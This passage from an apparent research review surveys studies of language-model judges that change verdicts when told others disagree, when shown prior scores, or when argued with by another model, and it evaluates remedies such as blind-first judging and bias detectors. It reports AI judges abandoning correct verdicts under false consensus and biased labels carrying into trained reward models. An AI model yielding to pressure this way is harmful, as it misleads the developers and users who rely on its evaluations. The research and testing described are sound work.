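The table shows the percentage of verdicts that had changed after the first and tenth challenges. The challenges include plain pushback, a false claim that other reviewers disagree, and an exchange with another language model that argues for the opposite verdict.

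| Challenge | Yes or no, first turn | Grade, first turn | Yes or no, tenth turn | Grade, tenth turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pushback | 14.0 | 0.5 | 26.7 | 12.3 |
| Claim that others disagree | 32.3 | 22.0 | 43.5 | 39.6 |
| Another model argues | 30.5 | 10.2 | 54.5 | 44.5 |

The false consensus had the largest effect on the first turn, and its effect leveled off after about four turns. An arguing model had a smaller effect at first on graded verdicts, but its effect kept growing. The researchers summarize these results as flip rates of 25% to 71% under scripted pushback and 62% to 91% against an arguing model. The ends of the second range match the lowest and highest task averages, so the range reflects differences between tasks more than between judges. The range is also higher than the tenth-turn figures, probably because it counts verdicts that flipped at any point.

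The paper also reports that yes-or-no verdicts flip three to four times as often as graded ones on the first turn, but its own figures give a smaller ratio, 1.5 to 3.5, for every challenge except plain pushback, which changed almost no grades on that turn. By the tenth turn the ratio is 1.1 to 2.4. Part of the gap comes from how changes are counted. A grade counts as changed only if it moves by at least two places, or from the midpoint to an extreme, while any switch between yes and no counts. A chain of judges that passes along grades may therefore look steadier than one that passes along yes-or-no verdicts, even when the judges' leanings have shifted by the same amount.

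On the five data sets with known labels, most flips moved the verdict away from the correct label (56% to 63% under scripted pushback, and 70% when another model argued). Of the 60 combinations of data set, scale and challenge, only three had a statistically significant majority of flips towards the correct label.

How much the share of flips for the worse reveals about the judges depends on their initial accuracy. A yes-or-no judge that is right 60% of the time and flips at random will lose a correct verdict in 60% of its flips, because it has more correct verdicts to lose. If a judge is right 75% of the time and 60% of its flips are for the worse, its wrong verdicts are twice as likely to flip as its right ones. The second judge shows some ability to tell right verdicts from wrong ones, but accuracy falls in both cases. If 30% of yes-or-no verdicts flip and 60% of the flips are for the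 worse, the judge loses six points of accuracy. If about half of the verdicts flip and 70% of the flips are for the worse, it loses about 20.

A judge's stability without pressure was a poor predictor of its stability under pressure. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest baseline rate of change, at 2%, but was the fourth easiest to move under sustained pressure. Agreement among the nine judges on an item before any challenge was a better predictor. Items with a narrow majority flipped more often in all 84 combinations the researchers checked, as the simple model of margins predicts.

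Reasoning may have helped too. The three judges that ran with reasoning switched on (Grok-4.1 Reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro) kept 79% to 81% of their verdicts on average across all types of challenge, while the other six kept 42% to 70%. The closest comparison is between the two versions of Grok-4.1, where the reasoning version kept 81% and the other kept 65%. However, the researchers did not design the experiment to test reasoning, and Google's models may differ from the others for other reasons.

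The researchers chose borderline items. On 100 unselected items from one of the safety data sets, the flip rates under scripted pushback were 5 to 13 points lower, while the rate against an arguing model was about the same. They had no human raters for comparison. The newest of the nine judges dates from early 2026, so the flagship models of late 2026 may behave differently.

### Majority size and a group's track record

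In a debate with several participants, a judge also learns how many of the others disagree and how accurate they have been so far. Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) studied both factors in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, but with models that answer questions rather than judge answers. Their benchmark, BenchForm, has 3,299 multiple-choice questions that test reasoning or language understanding. A model answers each question alone, and then again after six scripted agents have answered. In some versions it also reads earlier discussions of other questions, in which the six agents were always right or always wrong.

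The table gives the share of initially correct answers, in percent, that became wrong for the largest model in each of five families.

| Model | Wrong peers, no history | Wrong peers who were right before | Right peers who were wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 39.7 | 28.4 | 66.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 14.7 | 44.4 | 69.9 |
| Qwen2 72B | 28.9 | 30.5 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 24.4 | 37.9 | 26.6 |
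| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0 | 15.3 | 43.2 |
| Average | 23.5 | 31.3 | 47.2 |

The last column does not measure conformity, although Weng and colleagues call all three figures conformity rates. The peers there have just given the right answer, which the model also gave when alone, so a model that then answers wrongly has moved away from its peers. It may distrust a group that has been wrong so often, or it may be copying the pattern of wrong answers in the earlier discussions. A chain of judges would lose correct verdicts whether it copied unreliable predecessors or reacted against them, which is another reason to record the direction of changes.

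The size of the majority mattered more than the length of the history. When Llama 3 70B saw answers from peers who had been wrong before, reducing the majority from six to three lowered its error rate from 69.9% to 32.6%, while shortening the history from five discussions to one lowered it only to about 62%. Wrong answers from peers who had previously been right were more persuasive after a longer history, with Llama's error rate rising from 33.9% after one discussion to 44.4% after five.

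Dissent did not always reduce errors. When one of the six agents disagreed with the others, Qwen2 72B's error rate rose from 30.0% to 39.9%. Similarly, *LLMs Trust Their Own* found that a single correct peer left conformity almost unchanged on average.

The history in BenchForm consists of earlier questions, whereas all rounds of a debate concern the same item. Weng and colleagues' result therefore does not predict what happens in the second and third rounds of a debate, and it does not conflict with Ma and colleagues' finding that the average stayed level in those rounds. It is more relevant to a panel whose members keep seeing one another's verdicts over many items. Weng and colleagues also caution that agents in real systems may not see others' answers before giving their own. The models date from 2024, and the larger ones were more independent. Of the questions it answered correctly alone,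 Qwen2 with 72 billion parameters also answered 57.6% correctly after the two misleading histories, compared with 19.6% for the 7-billion-parameter version.

### Verdicts in sequence

The experiments above let judges exchange opinions or confront one judge with a claim. No published experiment seems to have built a longer chain of judges that grade answers with known correct verdicts. Hashemi and colleagues come close by testing sequences of agents that recommend songs, but a song recommendation has no correct verdict. In *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity*, each model sees up to three earlier decisions, but the experimenters wrote those decisions, so one model's mistake never reaches the next.

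The position paper *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports on agents that process applications one after another, each able to see the positions of earlier agents. With models of at least 70 billion parameters, later agents agreed with the first one in more than 99.9% of cases and corrected fewer than 0.1% of errors. If the same held for judges, verdicts after the first would add almost no information.

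Agreement this high could also come from shared mistakes, though, and we can't check that without each agent's blind decisions. The evidence on wording is easier to interpret because it compares two versions of the same data. When an earlier agent described an applicant's risk in hedged language, such as "slightly elevated but acceptable", later agents treated the mild remark as a warning and denied 23% more applications than after neutral wording. A judge that passes on a lukewarm comment with its score might have a similar effect on the next judge, but nobody has tested that.

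### From biased verdicts to a trained model

No published experiment appears to have trained a model on verdicts from judges that had seen other verdicts. There is evidence, though, that bias in labels carries over to the model trained on them.

*Alignment Tampering* (2026) tests this with two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, whose better answers were not already more biased. To check this, the researchers had a trusted scoring model pick the best of 4 answers and then the best of 16. The share of biased picks was slightly lower with 16 answers, falling from 15.6% to 13.4% for Qwen and from 17.6% to 14.8% for Llama. The researchers then trained a reward model, which scores answers during training, on a biased set of preference labels. Reinforcement learning with that reward model increased the bias in both models. In a related test, even a small fraction of biased examples was enough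 to make selection by the reward model favor biased answers.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports more ordinary biases. Gemma 2 and Llama 3 wrote longer answers, with more bold text and more paragraphs, after training on labels from a standard reward model.

The effect of other verdicts on a model trained on the judges' labels depends on what those verdicts have in common. If the cue favors answers at random, as most of the experimental cues do, a judge that follows it makes errors with no pattern, which add noise to the training data but don't give the new model a particular style. The risk is greater if the first judge in a chain consistently prefers long answers or answers from its own model. Later judges that follow it would make its preference look like a consensus, and a developer who kept only the labels on which all judges agree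 would treat the resulting mistakes as the most reliable data. An experiment could test this by training two copies of one model, one on labels from blind judges and the other on labels from the same judges in a chain, and comparing how much of the first judge's preference each copy acquires.

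## Model judges and human raters compared

Koo and colleagues showed crowd workers the same kind of majority statement that they showed model judges. Most of the models followed it more often than the people did, but GPT-4 did not follow it at all. The models date from 2024 or earlier. The evidence on prior scores is weaker because Kapetanovic and colleagues tested no human graders, and experiments with numerical estimates have given conflicting results on whether people or models move further towards an anchor.

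### What a fair comparison needs

To compare human raters with model judges, researchers have to give both the same items and the same cue, and count the cue's effect by the same rule. The items have to match because a cue changes close calls more often than clear ones. The chance rate also matters, since a score of 0.47 is above chance if chance is 0.25 but below it if chance is 0.5.

Both groups also need to judge the same items again without a cue, because some verdicts change on repetition alone. In an invented example, people change 20 of 100 verdicts when they judge again without a cue and 30 when they see one, while a model changes 5 without a cue and 20 with one. People change more verdicts with the cue, but it accounts for only 10 of their changes and 15 of the model's.

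Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured this noise for two small OpenAI judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. Each judge compared each of 29 pairs of good answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair differed from the judge's most common verdict. Some of this variation comes from the order of the answers, which Yagubyan shuffled between calls. The paper also cites earlier work that found about 20% inconsistency among human evaluators of generated text, but that figure probably describes disagreement between different people, so the two percentages don't show whether the models or the humans are more consistent.

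People are harder to test twice because they may remember their first choice, whereas a model normally has no memory of earlier calls. A human average also covers many raters, some of whom may follow every cue and others none, while a hundred calls to one model test only one rater.

### Crowd workers and the invented 85%

Koo and colleagues recruited 75 experienced crowd workers for their human bandwagon test. Each worker compared 15 pairs of answers to one question. They saw each pair twice, with a note below the answers that backed a different one each time, such as "Note: 85% of people believe that System A is better." The researchers calculated the share of biased pairs for each worker, then averaged those shares.

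The table compares this average with the results for three of the models. The second column gives the results for an irrelevant line about one of the systems, such as one about the fruit it likes.

| Rater | Majority statement | Irrelevant line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Vicuna (13 billion parameters) | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| ChatGPT | 0.86 | 0.06 | 0.80 |
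| GPT-4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random choice | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

Noise alone cannot explain the workers' 0.47. A rater who ignores the note and picks answer A with probability $p$ each time will match the note both times with probability $p(1-p)$, which is at most 0.25.

Ten of the 12 models that mostly kept to the reply format scored above 0.47. Koo and colleagues conclude that people were less biased, and they use Vicuna for the side-by-side comparison. Vicuna is an odd choice because it followed the irrelevant line almost as often as the majority statement. With the irrelevant line as the baseline, the workers reacted more to the majority statement than Vicuna did. ChatGPT is a better example of a model that yields to a claimed majority far more than people do.

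Two features of the experiment could have distorted the human bias figure. Workers who recognized a pair and repeated their earlier choice would count as unbiased, which would lower the figure. Workers received only $2.50 for 30 comparisons, and those in a hurry could have relied on the note to save time, which would raise it. The human sample was also smaller, covering 25 of the 50 questions.

A rough conversion allows a comparison between the workers and later judges. If on 47% of pairs a rater picks whichever answer the note backs, a note that opposes the rater's own choice changes that choice about 47% of the time. If the note always backs the worse answer, and raters would otherwise pick the better one 75% of the time, the note would change about 35 verdicts in 100. The six judges that Ye and colleagues tested in 2024 changed between 21 and 39 in 100, so the workers fall within that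 range. The five language models from 2026 that Lukassen and colleagues tested changed only 1 to 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance. For the workers to be that steady, chance would have to explain almost 30 of their 35 changes.

The older models mostly showed a stronger bandwagon effect than humans, but GPT-4 did not. The newest language-model judges probably follow a majority statement less than people do, though this inference compares results on different answer pairs. The inference does not extend to the typed decision models, the worst of which changed up to 27 verdicts in 100 beyond chance.

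Models can also conform less than people when the right answer is obvious. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, gave three open-weight models a text version of Asch's line experiment, in which five scripted participants agreed on a wrong answer. None conformed when the prompt presented the test as a routine group task, compared with about 37% for people. When the prompt described the test as a replication of Asch's experiment, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B conformed in 83.3% of cases, while the two Llama models still did not conform. gpt-oss-120B often stated the correct length before giving the group's answer, so it may have been acting out the result it had read about. Comparisons of models and people based on a famous experiment can therefore give very different results depending on whether the prompt names the experiment.

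### A planted first vote

The most realistic human evidence comes from a news site where readers vote comments up or down. According to MIT News, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor randomly manipulated the ratings of 101,281 comments on the site over five months, so that readers saw comparable comments with different scores. In *Social influence bias* (2013), they report that a planted positive vote made positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final ratings by 25% on average.

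This 32% can be put on roughly the same scale as the crowd workers' 0.47. Since the note in Koo and colleagues' test backed each answer once, the named answer would win half of the verdicts if nobody paid attention to it. Let $F$ be the share of pairs on which a rater follows the note both times, and $A$ the share on which the rater goes against it both times. The named answer then wins this share of the verdicts:

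$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{F - A}{2}$$

With $F = 0.47$, the share is at most 73.5%, an increase of up to 47% over one half. The 32% increase on the website would give 66%. For ChatGPT, the upper limit is 93%. The two human figures are fairly close, although one planted vote is a much weaker signal than a claimed majority of 85%.

The website's voters could also choose not to vote. Muchnik and colleagues attribute the herding to changed opinions, higher turnout and a general habit of voting comments up. A model judge has to give a verdict on every item, so only the changed opinions have a counterpart there, and they account for only part of the 32%.

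Negative votes had a different effect on readers, who corrected them. Most of the judges in the prior-score experiment instead marked answers down after seeing a failing score. But a stranger's downvote on a comment may look like spite, while the judges' prompts presented the score as a real earlier evaluation. People grading against a rubric might also have lowered their scores.

Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, writes that seeing earlier ratings creates path dependence, so the final rating depends partly on which votes happened to come first. On the website, later raters corrected a planted downvote but not a planted upvote. To look for the same asymmetry in a chain of model judges, an experiment would need to plant both favorable and unfavorable first verdicts.

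### The anchoring index

Anchoring in people's numerical estimates is usually measured with the anchoring index, which Jacowitz and Kahneman introduced in 1995. In their method, a calibration group first estimates a set of uncertain quantities without any anchor, and the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates become the low and high anchors. New participants compare the true value with one of the anchors before giving their own estimate. Like the measure that Huang and colleagues used, the index divides the difference between the two median estimates by the difference between the anchors. It is 0 if the anchors make no difference and 1 if estimates move as far as the anchors do. For example, one of the original questions asked for the length of the Mississippi. If the anchors were 500 and 2,500 miles and the median estimates were 1,100 miles after the low anchor and 2,080 after the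 high one (all invented numbers), the index would be 980/2,000, or 0.49. Bose uses a human average of 0.49 as a baseline.

Several experiments have compared models with people in this way. The table gives the index for each.

| Questions and model | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Same question set, GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| One question, ChatGPT | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Known facts, gpt-oss-120B | 0.49 | 0.00 |
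| Invented quantities, gpt-oss-120B | 0.49 | 0.95 |

The first row comes from *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), which takes its human figure from a separate study. The second is calculated from the averages in *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (2023), using the midpoints of its two anchor ranges, 10–20 and 100–200. After the low anchor, ChatGPT averaged 20.8 and the human participants averaged 22.5. After the high anchor, ChatGPT averaged 106 and the participants 80.5, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The last two rows compare Bose's results with the average from older human experiments.

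Bose's two rows may explain why the other comparisons conflict. gpt-oss-120B ignored the anchor for known quantities and nearly copied it for invented ones. Bose points out that copying may be rational there, because the anchor is the only information in the prompt. A test with equal numbers of known and invented quantities would give the model an average index of about 0.48, almost exactly the human figure, even though its answers didn't resemble people's on either kind of question.

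Anchor placement also matters. *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases* (2022) reused 14 of Jacowitz and Kahneman's 15 questions with GPT-3, but put the anchors a fixed percentage above and below the true answer. Such an anchor may be far outside the range people consider plausible for a familiar quantity but well inside it for an obscure one. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists 2,430 ways to run one anchoring test by combining nine models with different prompts, anchor distances, questions and rules for outliers. Its point is that such choices can lead researchers to different conclusions, so a gap of 0.16 between a model and people from separate experiments is weak evidence of a real difference.

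### When the presence of a score matters more than its size

The anchoring index can be applied to only one part of the prior-score experiment. Kapetanovic and colleagues mostly report how far the average score fell, which doesn't show how the verdict varied with the size of the prior score. For one summary that GPT-4.1 graded, they also report the slope of that relationship, 0.267, which equals the index if the relationship is linear. That is about half the human average of 0.49. When the prompt required a step-by-step analysis before the score, the slope was 0.506, slightly above the human average.

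Another result from the same summary shows the limits of the index. When the prompt told GPT-4.1 to disregard earlier scores, the slope was −0.007, which suggests no anchoring at all. Yet the average score still fell from 4.500 to 4.043 when a prior score was present. A simple model of the judge separates the two effects:

$$s(a) = b - c + k(a - b)$$

Here $b$ is the blind score, $a$ is the prior score and $s(a)$ is the informed score. The constant $k$ is the pull towards the prior score, and $c$ is a fixed penalty that applies whenever a prior score is present. Subtracting the score after a low anchor from the score after a high one cancels both $b$ and $c$, so the index measures only $k$.

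With the ordinary prompt, the published averages give $k \approx 0.27$ and $c \approx -0.04$, so almost the whole drop came from the pull. With the instruction to disregard earlier scores, they give $k \approx -0.01$ and $c \approx 0.47$, so the whole drop was a fixed penalty. An answer lost slightly more points in the second case, even though the index was about zero. For a program with a pass mark of 4.0, the penalty matters more than the index. The penalty may come from the attempt number or the revision notice rather than the score itself, because all three appeared together.

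Comparing each anchored score with the blind score reveals the penalty, but the penalty can look like a pull toward the prior score that varies in strength. A fixed drop of 0.457 from a blind score of 4.5 covers 13% of the distance to a prior score of 1.0 and 76% of the distance to a prior score of 3.9. A test therefore needs a blind condition and several prior scores, including some higher than the blind score. A pull would raise the verdict toward those higher scores, while a penalty would still lower it.

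Jacowitz and Kahneman's choice of anchors is also hard to copy for a model judge. GPT-4.1's blind scores for the creative-writing answer averaged 5.00, and their 15th and 85th percentiles are both 5. The two anchors would be equal, so calculating the index would require dividing by zero. Researchers would have to use a group of judges whose scores differ, or fix the anchors in advance and give human graders the same ones.

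A human rater who moved towards an earlier score would not necessarily be biased, so the comparison should also test whether the score deserved attention. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) measures this with source selectivity, which is the index for anchors that carry information minus the index for irrelevant anchors, both computed on logarithms of the estimates and anchors. Applied to grading, a rater who moves by 0.3 points per point after a competent grader's score and by nothing after a random number has a selectivity of 0.3. A rater who moves by 0.3 after both has a selectivity of zero and is simply anchored.

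It remains unclear whether prior scores anchor model judges more strongly than they anchor humans. The anchoring indices available for a judge range from about zero to 0.51, depending on the wording of the prompt, and the human average of 0.49 lies within that range. The judge's indices also come from a single summary and one model from 2025. The human average comes from people guessing quantities they did not know, whereas a grader can read the answer.

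### Larger biases on moral choices

The strongest claim that models exaggerate human biases comes from moral psychology. In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave 22 dilemmas to several language models and a representative sample of 285 people in the United States. The models showed a stronger omission bias, a preference for harm caused by doing nothing over harm caused by acting. Their advice also depended on whether a question was worded so that "yes" or "no" led to a given outcome. Kapetanovic and colleagues cite one such shift as 45% in models and 5% in people. The models also showed both biases in everyday dilemmas modelled on posts from a Reddit forum, while PsyPost reports that people did not.

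Unlike most of the comparisons above, this experiment gave the models and the human participants the same dilemmas. But it tested the effect of question wording and didn't tell either group what others had chosen, so it doesn't show how either group weighs another person's verdict. A model could be very sensitive to the word "no" and still be unaffected by what a majority chose.

Models can be much more biased than people on one test and much less biased on another. Bose also tested the sunk-cost effect, the tendency to continue a failing project because of money already spent. This effect raises the share of people who continue by about 35 percentage points, but it was practically absent in gpt-oss-120B under every condition. When the prompt did not name the experiment, the same model also showed almost no difference between choices described as gains and as losses, while people differ by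 about 50 points. The moral dilemma results are therefore weak evidence of how a judge would compare with a human grader who sees the same earlier score.

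## Trials of remedies

The simplest remedy is to keep other verdicts out of the judge's prompt. Where that is impractical, a developer can instruct the judge to ignore them or have a second model check its work. Researchers have tried both. Some instructions helped on some data, but none reliably removed the influence. Several of the reported gains may be partly due to test data in which the majority was always wrong. Nearly all of these trials used models from 2025 or earlier.

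### Removing the cue

Kapetanovic and colleagues call leaving out irrelevant metadata the direct safeguard, because a verdict that the judge never sees cannot influence it. They did not test this as a separate remedy, but their blind prompt shows how a judge scores without the metadata. It is still unclear what the judge loses when the metadata is left out.

Removing an anchor from the judge's prompt sometimes loses nothing. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026) compares the scores of models that process images and text with published averages for groups of people. The researchers found that including the human average in the judge's prompt as a target raised the judge's scores, which made the comparison with that average partly circular. Removing the target also makes the judge's task more like that of the raters in the original human experiments,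 who never had one.

Removing a cue can make a judge less accurate if the cue carried information. A weaker judge often does better by following a stronger one, which requires knowing the stronger judge's verdict. A judge checking whether a revision fixed a fault needs to know the fault, and any list of faults reveals that the earlier draft failed.

A developer can hide an earlier verdict from the judge and still use it, though. A program can combine it with the judge's blind verdict, using a rule based on how accurate each source has been. This approach is limited when neither source is very accurate, as in the company data of Kapetanovic and colleagues. The first model and the blind GPT-4.1 gave the same label to 313 of the 441 messages, and 167 of those labels (53%) were right. The first model was right on 52 of the other 128, GPT-4.1 on 48, and neither on 28. A rule based only on whether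 the two labels match therefore can't get more than 219 right, the first model's own total.

### Blind-first judging

In a blind-first protocol, the judge gives its verdict before seeing any others, and the program records it. The program can then combine the verdicts by a fixed rule, or show the judge the others and let it revise its own. Either way, no other verdict affects the judge's first reading of the answers. Asking for a revision takes an extra call per item, but it lets the developer measure how often the other verdicts lead the judge to change its verdict.

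*Who Makes the Decision?* (2026), an audit of a language-model pipeline that monitors cryptocurrency transactions for illicit activity, seems to contain the only direct test. The researchers inserted scores into the judge's prompt and also tried blind-first judging. They write that both results fit earlier evidence that numbers in a prompt anchor language models. They changed the pipeline's structure rather than its prompt because Lou and Sun had found that an anchor's effect persisted despite step-by-step reasoning, reflection and instructions to ignore it.

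The audit also raises a problem that experiments on a single judge miss. In a pipeline, a fixed rule often uses the same score that anchors the judge. If the rule blocks every transaction with a risk score above 90, it will block one that scored 95 even if a judge that can't see the score clears it. Before repairing the judge, a developer should check that its verdict affects the system's decision.

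Committing to a verdict before seeing the others doesn't by itself protect a judge from their influence. In *Jagged Judges*, every judge gave a verdict before being challenged, but a false claim that other reviewers disagreed still changed 32% of the yes-or-no verdicts on the first turn. Some of those changes may come from simply being asked again. Even so, it is probably safer to end the protocol after the blind verdict and leave the rest to a fixed rule.

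### Instructions to ignore a prior score

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested two additions to the scoring prompt, with GPT-4.1 scoring one summary. One was a warning that prior scores, attempt numbers and revision metadata "MUST NOT influence your judgment". The other required the judge to analyze each criterion separately, with evidence from the answer, before scoring. For each version they made 100 blind calls and 100 calls at each of four prior scores, from 1.0 to 3.9.

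The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published averages and slopes, assuming that each extra point in the prior score has the same effect.

| Prompt | Blind mean | Informed mean | Average shift | Slope | Shift at prior score 1.0 | Shift at prior score 3.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.245 | 3.817 | −0.429 | 0.267 | −0.82 | −0.05 |
| Warning | 4.500 | 4.043 | −0.457 | −0.007 | −0.45 | −0.47 |
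| Step-by-step analysis | 4.458 | 3.825 | −0.633 | 0.506 | −1.38 | +0.09 |

Adding the warning left the average shift about the same, with overlapping confidence intervals, while adding the step-by-step analysis clearly increased it.

The warning flattens the slope but adds a fixed penalty that shows up only in a comparison with blind scores, so it can be mistaken for a cure. By the calculated figures, it roughly halves the effect of a very low prior score but lowers scores by almost half a point after a prior score of 3.9, which barely mattered without the warning. Drafts that just missed the pass mark are probably common in a revision loop, so the warning could do more harm than good there.

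Looking only at informed scores would also mislead the developer into thinking the warning had helped. The warning raised the informed mean from 3.817 to 4.043, above the pass mark of 4.0, but it raised the blind mean slightly more, even though the blind prompt contained no metadata to ignore. It seems to have made the judge more generous in general. The step-by-step analysis also raised the blind mean, by 0.21 points, but left the informed mean almost unchanged, which accounts for its larger shift.

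The warning did better on the company's messages. The table gives the number of messages that GPT-4.1 labelled correctly under each prompt, blind and after it saw a wrong label.

| Prompt | 222 first-model errors, blind | 222 first-model errors, wrong label shown | 219 first-model successes, blind | 219 first-model successes, wrong label shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 48 | 25 | 167 | 150 |
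| Warning | 66 | 50 | 163 | 163 |
| Step-by-step analysis | 82 | 50 | 149 | 137 |

On the messages that the first model had labelled correctly, seeing a wrong label lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by 7.76 percentage points with the plain prompt and by 0.00 with the warning. The interval for the second figure runs from a loss of about five points to a gain of about five. With the warning, 7 of the 163 verdicts that were correct when blind (4.29%) still moved to the wrong label shown, so at least seven other messages must have gone from wrong to right. The same share was 10.18% with the plain prompt and 13.42% with step-by-step analysis.

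When the first model's label was wrong, the warning and step-by-step analysis both doubled the number of corrections GPT-4.1 made after seeing it, from 25 to 50. GPT-4.1 still made fewer corrections than it did with the same prompt and no label. Over all 441 messages, GPT-4.1 without the label was right on 215 with the plain prompt, 229 with the warning and 231 with step-by-step analysis. The first model alone was right on 219, so GPT-4.1 did slightly better than it with either of the improved prompts and no label.

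The warning also makes it easier to justify showing the label. With the plain prompt, correct earlier labels would have to fix 44% of the blind judge's remaining mistakes on the first model's successes to offset the damage from wrong ones. With the warning, they would have to fix 29% (16 of 56).

### Instructions and examples against the majority statement

*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* tested three additions to the system prompt. The first was a set of principles, including advice to make up one's own mind before looking at what others think. The judge could follow this only loosely, since it received the answers and the majority statement together. The second was a set of five worked examples for each type of bias. In one example, 90% of chemistry students choose the wrong formula for sulfuric acid, with an explanation that their choice is irrelevant. The third was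 a general request, naming no specific bias, to reflect on possible bias and correct for it.

The table gives accuracy in percent on 100 preference pairs.

| Judge | No majority statement | Statement | Statement, principles | Statement, self-reflection | Statement, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65 | 61 | 72 | 63 | 76 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68 | 40 | 66 | 61 | 80 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62 | 43 | 72 | 43 | 73 |
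| Llama 3.3 70B trained to reason | 62 | 42 | 54 | 59 | 64 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 50 | 68 | 57 | 75 |
| Average | 64 | 47 | 66 | 57 | 74 |

The examples raised average accuracy by 27 points, the principles by 19 and self-reflection by 10. With the examples, all five judges did better than they had without any majority statement, so the examples must have done more than cancel the statement's influence. They may have improved the judging in general, and they may also have taught the judges that the majority is wrong, which was true of every pair in this test. With only two answers to choose from, a judge that always rejected the majority's answer would have scored 100%. Wang and colleagues could separate the two explanations by adding statements that back the better answer, and by running the judges with each remedy but no statement.

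The researchers picked this data set as the one most vulnerable to bias, but of their four preference sets it had the smallest loss from the majority statement. The average loss was 17 points, compared with 38 on the worst-affected set. The remedies might work less well where the majority statement has a stronger effect.

Wang and colleagues also tried the remedies on 100 chemistry questions, where the majority statement had left average accuracy unchanged at 50%. Self-reflection raised accuracy by 8 points, probably a general improvement because there was no average loss to repair. The principles lowered accuracy by 2 points. The examples raised it by 4 on average, but Llama 3.3 70B gained 38 points and GPT-4o lost 13. Reasoning and ordinary models gained about the same from self-reflection on these questions, although Wang and colleagues conclude that it suits reasoning models particularly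 well.

In *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima (2024) used Koo and colleagues' benchmark to test two instructions that researchers give crowd workers to reduce bias. They told the judge either to be aware of a named bias or to answer as it thinks most people would. They also tested the common practice of asking for reasons. The score is again the share of pairs on which the judge follows the majority statement both times, so lower is better and random choice gives 0.25.

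| Instruction | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.524 | 0.214 |
| Give reasons | 0.368 | 0.165 |
| Be aware of the bias | 0.260 | 0.142 |
| Answer as most people would | 0.955 | 0.255 |

The reminder cut the score by half for GPT-3.5 and by a third for GPT-4. Each score covers about 6,000 pairs, so the drops are unlikely to be due to chance. But GPT-3.5's reduced score of 0.260 is no better than a random judge's, and the benchmark cannot show whether the model still follows the majority on a quarter of pairs or has become erratic. Sumita and colleagues acknowledge that the reminder also requires the developer to know in advance which bias to name.

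Telling the models to answer as most people would was considered a failure because it made both of them more likely to follow the statement of what most people prefer. But this instruction changes the task to predicting the majority preference, so a judge should use the statement. GPT-3.5 did so on almost every pair, while GPT-4 did so on only a quarter.

The baselines also show that such scores transfer poorly. Koo and colleagues had reported 0.00 for GPT-4 and 0.86 for ChatGPT on the same benchmark, probably with other versions of the models. A developer would need to test a reminder on the exact model in use.

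### A second model as checker

Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, left the judge's original prompt alone and trained a separate model to look for bias in its verdicts. They call it the Reasoning-based Bias Detector. It works in a loop:

1. The judge gives a verdict on an item that may contain a cue.
2. The detector reads the item, the verdict, the name of the judge model and definitions of four biases. It writes an analysis and ends with a yes or no on whether the verdict is biased.
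3. If the detector's label is no, the verdict stands. If it is yes, the judge receives the analysis and judges the item again.
4. The loop repeats until the detector finds no bias or reaches a maximum number of rounds.

To make training data for the detector, the researchers ran judges on the same items with and without a cue. They labelled a verdict as biased if the judge was right without the cue and wrong with it. A larger reasoning model then wrote an analysis of each verdict, and the researchers kept only the analyses whose conclusion matched the label. They trained detectors of four sizes, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on about 1,670 of these analyses.

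The bandwagon items were pairs of chatbot answers with an added statement that 90% of people believed the worse answer was better. The detector with 8 billion parameters raised the accuracy of all eight judges on these items, by 9.9 percentage points on average. The gain ranged from 5.4 points for Llama 3.1 70B (65.6% to 71.0%) to 19.4 points for Llama 3.1 8B (34.6% to 54.0%). GPT-4o went from 51.8% to 58.8%, still not far above chance. The paper's headline average gain of 18.5 points comes mostly from items that test a preference for long answers.

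Yang and colleagues also report that the share of items the judge got right both with and without the cue rose by only 4.1 points. The other 5.8 points of the accuracy gain must come from pairs the judge had got wrong even without the majority statement. On those pairs, the detector was correcting ordinary mistakes or steering the judge away from whatever the majority preferred. Steering away always helped, because the majority was wrong on every test item. As with Wang and colleagues' examples, the detector needs a test in which the majority is sometimes right.

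A comparison of the detector with other remedies used Llama 3.1 70B as the judge. Its accuracy on the bandwagon items was 65.6% with no remedy, 66.4% with an instruction to avoid the bias and 71.0% with the detector. Fine-tuning a model for grading did not by itself remove the bias. Of two such judges made by other developers, Skywork, built on Llama 3.1 70B, reached 66.4%, and Prometheus 2 reached 1.4%, so it almost never chose the better answer when told that a majority preferred the other one.

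The detector's analysis can become one more verdict for the judge to follow. In a printed example, GPT-4o-mini compares two explanations of the difference between the thymus and the thyroid, and chooses the one that 90% of people supposedly prefer. The detector writes that the other answer is more detailed, and that GPT-4o-mini, as a smaller model, may rely on outside cues such as majority opinion. The judge changes its verdict, correctly in this case. But the analysis showed which answer the detector preferred, and part of its argument was about the judge's reputation rather than the answers.

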